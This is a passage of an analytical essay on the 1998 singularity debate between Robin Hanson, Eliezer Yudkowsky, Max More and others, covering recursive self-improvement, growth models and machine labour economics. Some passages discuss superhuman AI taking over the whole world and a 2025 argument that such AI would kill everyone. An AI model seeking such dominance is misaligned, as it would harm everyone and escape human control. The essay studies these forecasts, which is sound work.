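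John Clark, another list member, thought the dispute might not matter. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Clark (1998) granted that Hanson had a good point, then asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but their rate of discovery rose astronomically. This is the better argument for a fast takeoff, since it does not require big wins. Hanson replied that he would first need to hear why the rate should rise so much. Clark had offered one reason, that an AI could pass on directly whatever it learned, without waiting for genes to change. Hanson accepted that this would make progress faster, other things being equal, but the disagreement was about how much faster and whether other things were equal.

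Neural nets have since done far better than McCluskey expected, and today's leading AI systems are based on them. Yudkowsky was right to list them and right that CYC would not lead to general intelligence. But neural nets needed decades of better hardware, more data and many refinements before they worked well, which is closer to Hanson's picture of how progress happens. They also succeeded in a way that Yudkowsky (1999) had ruled out in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he wrote that building a seed AI was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He expected it to take a tremendous amount of brilliant, original design.

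### Power, efficiency and intelligence

Yudkowsky (1998) explained the snaps and bottlenecks most fully in *Singularity Analysis*, an essay he wrote in response to the symposium. He used three quantities. Power is raw computing power. Efficiency, which he called optimisation in his posts, is how much intelligence the program gets out of that power. Intelligence is the ability to do useful things, such as writing better code or inventing better hardware.

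In the short run power is fixed, so the program's progress depends on the other two factors. A gain in intelligence lets the program optimise its own code, which frees up power and produces a further gain in intelligence. If each gain is half as large as the one before, the gains add up to twice the first, and the program stalls at what Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If each is nine-tenths as large as the one before, they add up to ten times the first. If each is at least as large as the one before, there is no limit until something else changes, and the program has passed its Transcend Point. Later the program becomes intelligent enough to improve its hardware as well, so its power also begins to grow with its intelligence.

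Yudkowsky guessed that the last serious bottleneck would come when the program had to understand its own architecture. Once it does, it can design new abilities instead of only tuning those it already has. EURISKO's acknowledged weakness was that it could not program new domains for itself. He expected the jump to begin below human level and pass it quickly, so More's human-level machine would hardly exist as a stage.

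He also expected this because a machine with every human ability would have the strengths of a computer as well. He imagined a combination of Deep Blue and the chess champion Garry Kasparov. It could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, "blink out" for a fraction of a second, and return having examined a million moves. A programmer with a similar built-in sense for code would have an enormous advantage over people, whose brains have a part for seeing but none for reading code.

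Yudkowsky also took seriously the possibility that AIs would stall at the human level. He observed that all humans operate at roughly the same level of intelligence, which might mark a universal bottleneck. He answered that human brains are designed by genes, through a process far less intelligent than a person, so we can't infer where a self-designing mind would get stuck from where that process did. This is a fair reply to the objection, but it gives no positive reason to expect a jump in intelligence.

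Yudkowsky also described how an AI could stall at human level. If programmers are more efficient than evolution, the AI might reach human level on a tenth of the brain's computing power, with no power to spare and no ability to improve on its creators' work. It could then stay there for years while hardware caught up, though he thought ten years was the upper limit. If programmers are much less efficient than evolution, they might need a hundred times the brain's computing power to run even a crude seed AI. Once that AI began to optimise itself, it would have all that power available, and the jump in its intelligence would be large.

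### Does feedback have to be explosive?

The argument continued after the official debate ended. On 24 September, in a thread called "AI big wins", Hanson translated Yudkowsky's description into equations and asked why a breakthrough was plausible rather than just one of many logical possibilities. Yudkowsky answered that if progress depends on the level already reached, so that y' = f(y), any reasonable function f yields a curve that is "either flat or sharp". For technology that raises the intelligence of its own inventors, he thought a realistic version was y' = e^y, whose solution reaches infinity in finite time.

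The general claim is mathematically wrong. If y' is the square root of y, for example, progress still speeds up further progress, but y grows only with the square of time and each doubling takes longer than the last. The specific equation does reach infinity in a finite time, but Hanson added constants to it and replied that this could still take centuries. In the simpler form y' = ae^(by), starting from zero, y reaches infinity after 1/(ab) years. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.5, this is 200 years.

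Hanson also thought, correctly, that the equation closely resembled the Moore's law argument that Yudkowsky had not defended. If y is the natural logarithm of computer speed, setting a to 1/4 and b to 1 gives a curve that passes through every doubling in the table above and reaches infinity after four years. Two weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had offered to bet all his worldly possessions that an AI would not follow an equation of the form y' = P(y).

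Hanson then gave a reason to doubt that gains would sustain themselves. An optimised AI can carry out each idea faster, but it will have tried the easiest and most promising ideas first, so the remaining ones are harder. "Now _that's_ the kind of argument I wanted to hear!" Yudkowsky wrote, though Hanson pointed out that he had made it in his original comment on Vinge. Yudkowsky agreed that any one level of intelligence would work through its ideas in this way, but he was interested in the succession of levels. In his account, a given AI would exhaust its potential within hours or get stuck in a run that would take centuries, and in either case its programmers would adjust it and try again.

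To explain why human progress looks smoother, Yudkowsky asked Hanson to imagine a world in which all physicists had the same mind. Nobody would discover Newtonian gravitation until all of them were Newtons, and they would all remain Newtons until they became Einsteins. Real societies contain many levels of ability, so a genius eventually gets past every bottleneck and no breakthrough continues forever. An AI, by contrast, becomes more capable with each improvement it makes to itself, and it either can make the next one or is stuck until somebody helps it.

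Hanson answered that programmers would also try the best architectural changes first. Yudkowsky said he meant changes the AI makes to itself, and that every jump in intelligence gives it a new list of ideas. Hanson granted this but pointed out that many familiar growth processes also generate new ideas as they go, and that this had rarely led to faster-than-exponential growth. He complained that they seemed to be going in circles.

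### Whether history counts as evidence

Hanson and Yudkowsky kept repeating their arguments because they disagreed about what could settle the question. On the third day, in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) had asked where Yudkowsky drew his conclusions from, "if not by analogy with other intelligence growth processes?" Hanson concluded from past growth that easy big wins are very rare and that the whole economy improves together, which made him doubt that one isolated program would race ahead.

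Yudkowsky said that nature contains no self-enhancing intelligences. He argued that humans are improved by a separate process, evolution, whereas a seed AI optimises itself. Hanson objected that cultures enhance themselves all the time, because they can choose what to teach the young.

Yudkowsky still argued from history, citing writing, the printing press, and the arrival of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, as a sudden leap after ages of stability. Hanson replied that these were analogies, and that they showed the wrong kind of jump, because such breakthroughs had raised the rate of growth but the number of Cro-Magnons had not increased a hundredfold in a few years. He thought history therefore suggested faster future growth but came nowhere near supporting "AI gods in a few weeks". Yudkowsky answered that intelligence itself had jumped and had then sped up culture and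 population. He argued that it had never fed back into the evolution that produced it, and that a seed AI would provide that feedback.

On 17 September Hanson listed ten processes, from the evolution of the biosphere to the growth of cities and progress in computer hardware, and asked Yudkowsky which he would accept as relevant. Yudkowsky replied, "None, of course." He said that he was simulating a specific design, described in *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998), and that analogies were worthless, including those in his favour. In an earlier post he had called a contest of analogies basically unresolvable.

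Hanson then asked for the theory in measurable terms. He noted that machines were already vastly faster than people at arithmetic, so "a billion times human power" had no clear meaning. He suggested measuring intelligence by the income it can earn, and asked for precise versions of "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining". Yudkowsky refused, writing that he could fake an elaborate graph from EURISKO's runs and past trends in computing, but it would be "a statistical lie".

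That was honest, but it left him with little support. A new mechanism can break an old pattern, and he was right that the growth of cities might be no guide to a program that rewrites itself. But having rejected all comparisons, he had to rely on his model alone, and it was a roughly half-complete description of a program that nobody had built. He himself said that his theory had advanced enough "to disprove, but not to prove".

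### What he said he could build

Yudkowsky was confident partly because he believed he could build such an intelligence himself. On 18 September he wrote that, given computing power equal to a human brain and a "Manhattan Project" to help him, he could have an intelligence with transhuman scientific abilities running within five years. The singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. He thought it would probably take ten years with much less computing power, for which a substantial fraction of the existing internet would be enough. "We passed the point of no return in 1996," he added. His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", which he described as a target date, not a prediction.

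The following June, when asked whether he had started building, Yudkowsky (1999) said in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* that he was designing a programming language first, because existing software methods could not handle the complexity. *The Plan to Singularity* set a target date of 2010, and preferably 2005, so that AI would arrive before nanotechnology made it possible to wipe out humanity. He helped found the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to carry out the work, and soon afterwards thought a small private team might be enough.

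Both dates passed without a seed AI. The five-year claim was never strictly tested, because Yudkowsky never got his Manhattan Project. But the program, the part on which he had claimed the most expertise, was still missing after hardware had stopped being an obstacle. In the "AI big wins" thread he estimated that 10 trillion operations a second would be enough for a program that understood its own architecture to improve itself far beyond human level, and a single AI chip now exceeds that many times over.

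Yudkowsky's aims changed more than his belief in rapid self-improvement. In 1998 he wanted the singularity as soon as possible because he expected a superintelligence to work out for itself what was right. He later gave up that view and devoted himself to making such machines safe. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he still wanted a Manhattan Project, now on an island, where researchers could collaborate without their publications hastening the end of the world.

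### The argument resumed

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the dispute in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. In the debate, which they later published, Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor considering a company called UberTool. The company plans to build a set of tools that improve one another, keep them to itself until its costs are extremely low, and then suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that it had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the order of inventing animal or human brains. He and Hanson agreed that most companies, with their ordinary tools, would not qualify, but disagreed about whether self-improving AI was the exception.

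Yudkowsky also returned to Moore's law, this time addressing Sullivan's earlier point. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he imagined giving Intel's chip engineers only computers from 1998, or sealed computers from 2018. He expected neither to change their pace much, because computing power was not what limited them. So chips do help design chips, but the loop is weak as long as human brains do most of the thinking, and becomes strong when the researchers themselves run on the chips. The past half century of computer-aided design is therefore no evidence for an explosion, but for the same reason it may not be evidence against one.

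In 2013 he wrote a long paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligent a mind becomes when it uses its added intelligence to improve itself. He had already asked in *Singularity Analysis* whether each gain leads to a larger or smaller one, but his method had changed a great deal. The announcement, *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described a project of writing formal models and stating how each relates to historical experience, so that researchers could use the record to rule some out. Hanson had asked for much the same thing in 1998. Yudkowsky even used human evolution as evidence, though he had once told Hanson that nobody could draw conclusions from one system to the other. Brains had grown steadily over millions of years, and he argued that this would be unlikely if the returns on better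 brains had been falling sharply.

He presented the paper as an open problem and did not claim to have calculated how fast a takeoff would be. By 2025 his public case no longer centred on speed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of the institute Yudkowsky had helped to found, argued that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and called for an international halt. Their main reason is that developers cannot reliably determine such a machine's goals. That would be a danger even if the machine took ten years to become superhuman, so the book's argument depends much less on a sudden jump than his 1998 comment did.

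## Hanson's objection from the economics of growth

Hanson agreed with Vinge more than his exchanges with Yudkowsky suggest. In his symposium comment, he expected a wider variety of minds to begin appearing within a century, including uploads that people had sped up and started to modify. He also expected spurts of economic growth, partly because uploads would offer some easy improvements and partly because they would remove the biological limit on how fast the economy can add human workers. But he did not accept Vinge's argument that smarter minds would produce still smarter ones at an ever faster rate, because he thought it depended on an undefended assumption about how hard it is to become smarter.

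### The self-improving engineer

Hanson wrote that some people imagine a single engineer redesigning itself to be 1 percent smarter. Greater intelligence shortens the time that mental tasks take, while the task of gaining another 1 percent stays as hard as before. Suppose that the first gain takes a week. The engineer now works 1 percent faster, so the next gain takes 1/1.01 weeks, the one after that takes 1/1.01² weeks, and so on:

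1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + ... = 1/(1 − 1/1.01) = 101 weeks

Infinitely many improvements fit into a little under two years, and intelligence goes to infinity at the end of that period. This calculation is the recursive Moore's law calculation in smaller steps.

If the engineer makes the easiest improvements first, later ones take more work. When each gain needs 1 percent more work than the one before, the extra work cancels the extra speed and every gain takes exactly a week. Intelligence then grows exponentially, doubling about every 70 weeks, and after 101 weeks the engineer is 2.7 times as smart. If each gain needs 2 percent more work, each step takes longer than the last, and after 101 weeks the engineer is only about twice as smart. So an increase of just 1 percent in the work needed at each step is enough to turn an infinite result into ordinary exponential growth.

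One of Hanson's four examples of improvement getting harder was schooling. Students get smarter as they learn, and they learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable concepts first and the value of further schooling eventually falls. Schooling is a rather poor analogy for a self-redesigning machine, because a student can't redesign the brain that does the learning.

Factory workers also improve with practice, but their gains slow according to a power law. For example, if each doubling of total output cuts the labour per unit by a fifth, the tenth such cut takes 512 times as much production as the first. But such a curve usually describes people who repeat one process. A firm that replaces the process starts a new curve, and a machine that redesigns itself might do the same many times.

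His third example was the Flynn effect, the large rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. Hanson attributed it to better ways of thinking and teaching, and pointed out that the rise had been steady rather than accelerating. The feedback is weak, since people with higher scores do not directly raise anyone's score further. IQ also has no natural unit, because testers score people by comparing them with others, so a steady rise in scores need not mean a steady rise in problem-solving ability.

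Chip design is the best of the four examples because it bears directly on how quickly the work gets harder. Computers had made engineers effectively smarter for decades without accelerating Moore's law, and Hanson concluded that the design tasks had become harder. But human thought still limited the whole process, and difficulty that rose fast enough to offset better tools might not rise fast enough to offset engineers who think a thousand times faster.

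### Level effects and growth effects

Hanson also considered whether Vinge's claim could be about the growth of the economy. Economists distinguish between a level effect, which raises output once, and a growth effect, which raises the rate at which output grows from then on. Suppose that an economy produces 100 units and grows by 3 percent a year. One invention raises output by half at once but leaves the growth rate alone, while another adds nothing at first but doubles the growth rate to 6 percent:

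| Years from now | No invention | Level effect | Growth effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| 10 | 134 | 202 | 179 |
| 20 | 181 | 271 | 321 |
| 50 | 438 | 658 | 1,842 |

The level effect equals about 14 years of ordinary growth and never exceeds that. The growth effect overtakes it in the fifteenth year, and the gap keeps widening.

Hanson argued that being smarter, or having a faster clock, reduces the time that calculations take. This lowers the cost of some kinds of production once, so world output jumps once, but it doesn't imply anything about the growth rate afterwards. The same distinction applies to a suggestion that list member Max M Rasmussen made shortly after the debate, which Hanson quoted. Rasmussen thought that good programmers were ten times as productive as poor ones, and that educating billions of people far better might make production 10 to 100 times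 better. Even a hundredfold gain would be a one-time increase in output, equal to about a century of growth at the world economy's usual pace of doubling every 15 years.

The argument is right about a single speed-up, but computers had been getting faster for decades, and a gain in the level of output that recurs every year raises the growth rate. The size of this effect depends on computing's share of production costs. If that share is 2 percent and the price of computing halves every two years, computing adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. If computers also did the work of people, the share could become far larger. Hanson made this calculation himself soon after the debate.

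Hanson allowed one way a level effect might lead to faster growth. A gain in intelligence makes the economy larger, and there are grounds for suspecting that larger economies grow faster. But that process would have been going on for millennia, so he saw no reason for it to produce faster growth than the historical acceleration already suggested.

Hanson also pointed out that the vast economic literature on growth offered little support for a simple link between growth rates and either intelligence or clock speed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because economists usually seem to choose equations that rule out explosive growth, as Sandberg observed in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). In a common type of model, knowledge X grows at the rate X' = gX^φ, where g is a constant. Growth is exponential if φ is 1, and knowledge becomes infinite in finite time if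 φ is greater than 1. (Hanson's engineer with constant difficulty corresponds to a φ of 2.) Some modellers had rejected the infinite case as implausible. Sandberg thought that was a mistake, because a model that reaches infinity may still describe growth accurately until some factor outside the model intervenes.

### Processor speed and progress

Vinge's written reply to Hanson was mostly about whether people could understand superhuman minds, so on the second day of the debate Hanson turned to Vinge's argument from faster simulation. He gave two counterexamples to the claim he found there, that progress speeds up with the processors involved:

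- Progress had sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years that ended about a century ago, although the processors doing the work, human brains, had not become any faster.
- Computer processors had become enormously faster over the past century, and progress had not sped up much.

The history of brains shows that progress can accelerate without faster processors, but faster processors could still accelerate it, because several causes can have the same effect. The history of computers is the more serious counterexample, unless Finney was right that computers had not yet reached the threshold at which they affect the overall rate of progress.

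Yudkowsky thought Finney had put the point too abstractly. He argued that the speed of existing processors made no difference because they were not intelligent, and that it would start to matter once they were. He called it obvious that, all else being equal, progress is proportional to processor speed, provided that problem-solving is the main bottleneck or that physical tools can work on the same time scale. This answers the counterexample about computers, but by adding those conditions he concedes most of Hanson's argument, which was that problem-solving is only one of many things an economy needs.

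Hanson derived a two-year doubling time from Finney's measure, total computing power. That is growth of 41 percent a year, compared with less than 5 percent for an economy that doubles every 15 years. Hanson granted for the sake of argument that computing power would keep growing at the same rate even after it dominated the economy. Any economist would call such growth explosive, but Hanson was still not sure that it was fast enough to be Vinge's scenario.

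Finney also doubted that economic growth was the best measure, because laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them. He expected a kind of "social shear", in which some people push ahead, others hang back, and still others try to hold society together. He added that shear strain often ends in catastrophe. Hanson replied that there have always been more ideas than people can implement, and that the rate at which society absorbs changes has long limited growth.

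Yudkowsky agreed that shear already existed but did not expect it to last. He argued that positive feedback pushes a process to one extreme. He thought superhuman minds that controlled nanotechnology would take over the whole world or none of it, not just the rich countries.

Hanson's reply about absorption is convincing when inventions have to pass through human customers and firms, but less so for machines that build their own factories, the case Yudkowsky had in mind. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky gave evidence about how soon machines could do that.

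On 18 September Hanson asked why, if so many people expected explosive growth, he could find no coherent published analysis supporting it. The closest he had found was a paper of his own.

### A model of explosive growth

The paper appeared in June 1998 in the *Journal of Transhumanism*, as Bostrom announced in *Volume 2 of the JTH!* (1998). In it, Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow as fast as computing power. He used a simple model of saving and investment with these quantities:

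| Symbol | Meaning | Value for 1995 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n | Growth rate of world population | 1.4% a year |
| g | Growth rate of consumption per person | 2% a year |
| p | Discount rate, or how quickly people value the future less | 3% a year |
| a | Risk aversion, which also measures how much less people value extra consumption as they get richer | 1 |
| r | Market rate of return, which the investor receives | 5% a year |
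| i | Internality, the fraction of a project's total return that the investor receives | 0.5 |
| s | Savings, the fraction of the world's capital that goes into making more capital | 0.34 |
| A | Total return on the worst project that investors fund, including benefits to other people | 10% a year |

Capital here includes skills and knowledge as well as machines and buildings. Three equations connect the quantities.

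- r = p + a g. People who expect to be richer later need a higher return before they will save, because extra consumption will then matter less to them.
- r = i A. The investor receives only part of the total return, for instance because others copy the invention.
- g + n = s A. Total consumption grows at a rate equal to savings times the return on them.

Technology comes in through A, which falls as s rises because investors fund the best projects first.

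The first two equations give A = (p + a g)/i. Substituting this into the third gives g + n = s(p + a g)/i. Collecting the terms in g and then adding n back gives

g + n = s(p − a n)/(i − a s)

Hanson printed the right-hand side, with a equal to 1 in the numerator, as the formula for g, but it is the formula for g + n. His 1995 figures confirm this. They give 0.34 × (0.03 − 0.014)/(0.5 − 0.34), or 3.4 percent, which is the growth of total consumption. Subtracting 1.4 percent for population growth leaves the correct 2 percent per person. He also printed one of his conditions backwards, since the model requires p to be greater than a n. Neither error affects his historical table or his conclusions.

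The denominator, i − a s, is what makes very fast growth possible. As savings approach i/a, it shrinks towards zero and growth shoots up. With everything else at its 1995 value, higher savings go with the following rates:

| Savings (s) | Total return on the worst project (A) | Market return (r) | Growth per person (g) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.34 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 0.45 | 32% | 16% | 13% |
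| 0.49 | 160% | 80% | 77% |

At 77 percent a year, consumption per person would double in less than eleven months, compared with 35 years at the 1995 rate.

Growth becomes so sensitive because, at a high savings rate, technology has to supply very little of each additional point. When growth rises by one percentage point, investors want one more point of market return. Since they receive only half of what a project produces, the total return has to rise by two points. At a savings rate of 0.34, those two points supply 0.68 points of growth, and technology has to supply the other 0.32. At a savings rate of 0.49, they supply 0.98 points, leaving only 0.02 for technology.

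Hanson described the result as two modes of growth. In the slow mode, human impatience largely sets the rate of return, and better technology mainly raises savings. In the fast mode, savings can hardly rise further, so better technology raises returns and growth instead.

### Marginal projects, races and bottlenecks

Saving more would not by itself move the economy down the table. For savings to settle at 0.49, good opportunities must be so plentiful that even the worst project investors fund returns 160 percent a year. Hanson considered this the hardest condition for a new technology to meet. The return on that worst project, which economists call the marginal project, sets the market rate because investors will not accept less from one project than they could get from another. A technology that makes only a few projects very productive does not raise the marginal project's return.

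Hanson argued that the wonderful projects need not raise average growth, because investors usually compete to be first. Nobody owns the long-term right to develop a new kind of car or colonise the moon. Suppose a project would return 5 percent if started now and 20 percent if everyone waited ten years for better technology. If 5 percent is the market rate, somebody will start now rather than let a rival do so, and the extra value of waiting is lost. Microsoft's dominance of operating systems gave it many attractive investments, but rivals had earlier spent heavily in the hope of winning that position. Hanson concluded that a technology that makes a moderate number of projects much more productive may have no effect on growth if investors see it coming.

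That proviso matters for the argument with Yudkowsky, who expected a seed AI to jump ahead suddenly. Investors cannot use up the gains from a breakthrough in advance if they don't expect it.

A technology broad enough to improve the marginal project also has to get past bottlenecks. Production needs land, energy, raw materials, specialised workers, distribution, courts and regulatory approval, among other things, and any one of these that lags behind eventually limits production. Hanson pointed out that even almost free electricity generation would have only a minor short-term effect on the economy, because most of what consumers pay for is distribution. The cost of training people who understood both computers and the businesses that used them had similarly limited the effect of cheap computers.

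These arguments work well against nanotechnology or faster computers alone, but less well against machines that can do any human job. Such machines would supply specialised labour and training in every industry at once, and they could design better equipment for transmitting electricity as well as generating it. Land, energy, the time that physical processes take and possibly regulators would still limit growth. Hanson had asked anyone who expected explosive growth to explain in standard economic terms why a technology would improve almost all forms of capital. Human-level AI is the most plausible candidate for such a technology, but his paper did not examine it separately.

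### The date near 2150

Hanson thought that no single technology was likely to push the economy into the fast mode quickly, but that all technologies together might do it gradually. To estimate when this might happen, he used the model to calculate s/i, savings as a fraction of internality, for four dates. If a equals 1, the economy enters the fast mode as s/i approaches 100 percent.

| Year | Growth per person | Population growth | Savings relative to internality |
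| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1750 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 13% |
| 1825 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 34% |
| 1905 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 50% |
| 1995 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 68% |

From 1825 to 1995 the last column rose by about 0.2 points a year. At that pace, the remaining 32 points would take 160 years, until about 2150.

The forecast depends on weak data and on which column is extended. Hanson warned that the growth figure for 1750 was very crude and came from only two countries. He calculated the last column from the growth rates and his assumptions about preferences, so the forecast of an explosion extrapolates a transformed version of past growth. If growth per person is instead extended in a straight line from 1825 and 1995, it reaches only about 3.1 percent in 2150, a slight increase.

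The date also depends on population growth. If the population had been growing at 0.9 percent in 1995, close to today's rate, s/i would have been 58 percent instead of 68. At the same pace, the fast mode would arrive about fifty years later. Hanson called the outcome "possible, though not obvious".

### Where the model is weakest

Hanson chose the internality of 0.5 "somewhat arbitrarily" and said that ignorance about its true value was cause for concern. The value does not affect the projected date as long as it stays constant, because s/i depends only on growth rates and preferences. But it strongly affects how much growth a given technology produces. Combining the first two equations gives g = (i A − p)/a. If every project returned 160 percent and investors kept half the return, consumption per person would grow by 77 percent a year. If they kept only a tenth, because rivals copied everything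 at once, it would grow by 13 percent.

This form of the equation also weakens Hanson's requirement that savings be carefully balanced near the internality parameter, and Sandberg's similar view that the fast mode needed fine-tuning. In steady growth, savings adjust to returns, and once returns are high enough, savings largely settle near the internality parameter on their own. If projects return 160 percent and internality is 0.55 instead of 0.5, people save 0.54 instead of 0.49, and growth is 85 percent instead of 77. Finding a technology with such high returns remains difficult.

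Another assumption is that people's preferences stay as evolution shaped them. Hanson derived the 3 percent discount rate partly from genetics. He reasoned that a child carries half a parent's genes, so parents should value resources for the next generation about half as much as their own. An upload that copies itself has no such reason to discount the copy's interests. A lower discount rate would raise growth somewhat, but the rate matters little when returns are very high.

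The model also treats all capital as one kind. Computers, roads and education therefore cannot improve at different speeds, and the bottlenecks that Hanson discussed in words do not appear in his equations. The equations also do not explain how technology improves, because the function that relates A to savings only summarises the projects possible at the time. The model can therefore show what AI would have to achieve for growth to explode, but not whether AI would achieve it, which is what Vinge and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

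Population growth is the most serious problem. The human population grows by one or two percent a year, and Hanson noted that his results hold only if that rate does not double. A factory could produce machine workers far faster, and anyone with enough hardware could copy an upload in moments. In that case n would exceed p, and the formula would no longer apply. The slow mode is therefore assured only if minds cannot be copied, but Hanson had accepted in his comment that copyable minds would probably appear within a century.

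### Hanson's own forecasts of faster growth

On 27 September, a week after the debate closed, Hanson reminded the list that he had never said the singularity would not happen. He had said only that its supporters had not clarified what it was or given a coherent argument for it. He was not predicting slow growth, and even had what he called a pro-singularity argument, based on the history of the world economy.

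On 5 June, the same month that the paper that gave the date 2150 came out, Hanson wrote in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) that the economy might move within about fifty years to a new mode in which it doubled every one month to four years. The full paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), was first dated 11 September, during the debate. A revision from 2000 divides human history into three modes. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers. Under industry, it is approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years but has not yet reached it. Growth was about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and is about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another jump of similar size followed, output would double about every two weeks.

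In April 2000, Hanson said the revised paper predicted an economic "singularity". This is a bold conclusion to draw from so few past transitions, especially since the estimates for prehistoric times are very rough. It also conflicts with the date of 2150, but Hanson got that date by following a gradual trend in savings, whereas in the revised paper he asked what would happen if a rare kind of jump occurred again. The jumps are growth effects, so his point about level effects does not rule them out.

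Ten years later, in an essay quoted by the economist Kling (2008), Hanson explained how growth could accelerate even though innovators use up the easiest ideas. Using them up slows growth, but a larger economy can explore more innovations, which speeds it up. His 1998 examples had concentrated on the first effect. Whether growth accelerates depends on which effect is larger, and that may differ from one era to the next.

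The growth modes still did not explain what would cause the next jump. On 28 September, Hanson said his best explanation so far was that growth is limited by how fast the labour force can grow, and that uploads or AI would remove this limit. In a follow-up, he agreed that smarter workers were contributing more to growth than larger populations were. But he was looking for something that could greatly change the growth rate. He did not know how to make people learn much faster, whereas the number of workers could grow much faster.

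Two days later he had a model of it, which he announced in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998). In the paper itself, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, gave human labour a weight of 0.25 in production, ordinary computers 0.02, and other capital 0.5. General technology improves by 1 percent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7 percent a year. Steady growth is then

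(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7)/(1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 percent a year

Once machines can replace workers, the 0.25 that belonged to human labour moves to computers:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7)/(1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 percent a year

In this calculation, the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years, although nobody becomes smarter and technology improves no faster than before. Growth rises tenfold because factories can make labour, which used to increase by 1.5 percent a year, at a price that keeps falling.

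Hanson regarded these figures as conservative, since he had assumed that faster growth would not speed up technical progress. But he also assumed that producers could build machine workers instantly and that the workers never wore out, and both assumptions raise the estimated growth rate. If a few jobs remain exclusively human, with a weight of 0.05, the doubling time lengthens to 27 months. Human wages could eventually fall as fast as computer prices, though people who owned a constant share of capital could still grow rich.

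*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) found that, across the models it reviewed, self-replicating machines would generally raise the growth rate dramatically, even if they only automated production.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with accumulated experience, so that faster growth does speed up progress. In this version, reducing the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Reducing it to 0.24 left no steady rate, and growth accelerated without limit.

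## The case for rapid but continuous change

In his model of machine workers, Hanson assumed that producers could build them instantly. Several other commenters thought that most of the time would go into building things and getting people and firms to use them. They expected superhuman intelligence to transform the world quickly by historical standards but without a sudden break.

### More's two assumptions

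In his comment, which Brin and colleagues (2013) reprinted in *Vinge's Singularity Concept*, More attacked two assumptions that he found in Vinge's essay:

1. Once AI reaches the human level, superintelligence follows quickly and almost automatically.
2. Once superhuman intelligence exists, everything changes within hours, days or at most a few weeks, and the old rules stop applying.

In response to the first, More granted that developers could easily get weak superhumanity by running a human-level mind faster. But the faster mind would still have to wait for experiments and slower colleagues, and it would still have a limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. He saw no reason why it should make instant progress on intelligence itself, since human cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not made anyone smarter. He also did not think that speed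 alone gave an AI much of an advantage, because a community of people can divide up the thinking.

The comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker than it looks, because they cannot copy a brain, change one part and run both versions. Researchers can do this with a program, and the program could do it to itself. In his reply to More, Yudkowsky also expected an AI with a built-in sense for code to program faster and better than the people who built it. Dividing the work helps only when the parts do not depend on one another. A thousand mathematicians can check a thousand cases at once, but they cannot save much time on a proof in which each step depends on the one before.

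More also weakened his position by conceding that creating a superintelligence should be harder for people than creating something smarter still would be for the superintelligence. If the first step beyond human level takes 20 years and each further step takes half as long as the one before, the fifth takes 15 months and the tenth about two weeks, so the runaway still happens, only later. To rule it out, More needed to show either that later steps would be only slightly easier or that something outside the AI would slow them down.

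### What a superintelligence would need

More attacked the second assumption by pointing to outside obstacles. He wrote that the idea of a world transformed overnight "comes more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist". A superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would mostly have to work at the pace of the large organisations around it, though it would speed them up a little. Even if superintelligence arrived suddenly, More expected its effects to be continuous.

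His precedent was the office computer. Businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity had apparently begun to improve only in the last few years, as companies reorganised their work around them. This is good evidence that a useful technology can take decades to raise productivity. But the delay came from human managers and employees learning new ways to work, so it is weaker evidence that a company run by machines from the start would be delayed too.

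In More's view, the speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. One or a few would not accelerate development much. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from a closer integration of people and machines, and that this kind could quickly become widespread. Change would then be faster, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought enormous gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

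More underestimated how much the condition about numbers matters for AI. Enhancing a million people requires a million operations or devices, whereas anyone with enough hardware can run a million copies of a program. If each copy thinks a thousand times faster than a person, together they do as much thinking in a year as a billion people. He discussed millions of superfast minds and predicted "some impressively swift improvements", but he did not explain why such a large increase would produce only that.

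More wrote that physical changes would take time unless "full-blown nanotechnology and robotics" appeared before the superintelligence. This is a large exception, because Bostrom thought in his own comment that a superintelligence could quickly develop nanotechnology, in which case it would matter little which came first. But Bostrom offered this as a plausible guess, and developing nanotechnology would itself require the experiments More described.

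Vinge did not really answer these points. On the speed of the transition, he mainly referred More to his own argument about simulation, but that argument concerns how fast machines can think, and More had already granted that they could think fast.

### Whether leads grow faster than technology spreads

Sandberg was interested in how rapid change would affect the differences between people. If the leaders advance faster than their technology spreads to everyone else, one small group might become dominant. If the technology spreads faster, the others keep up.

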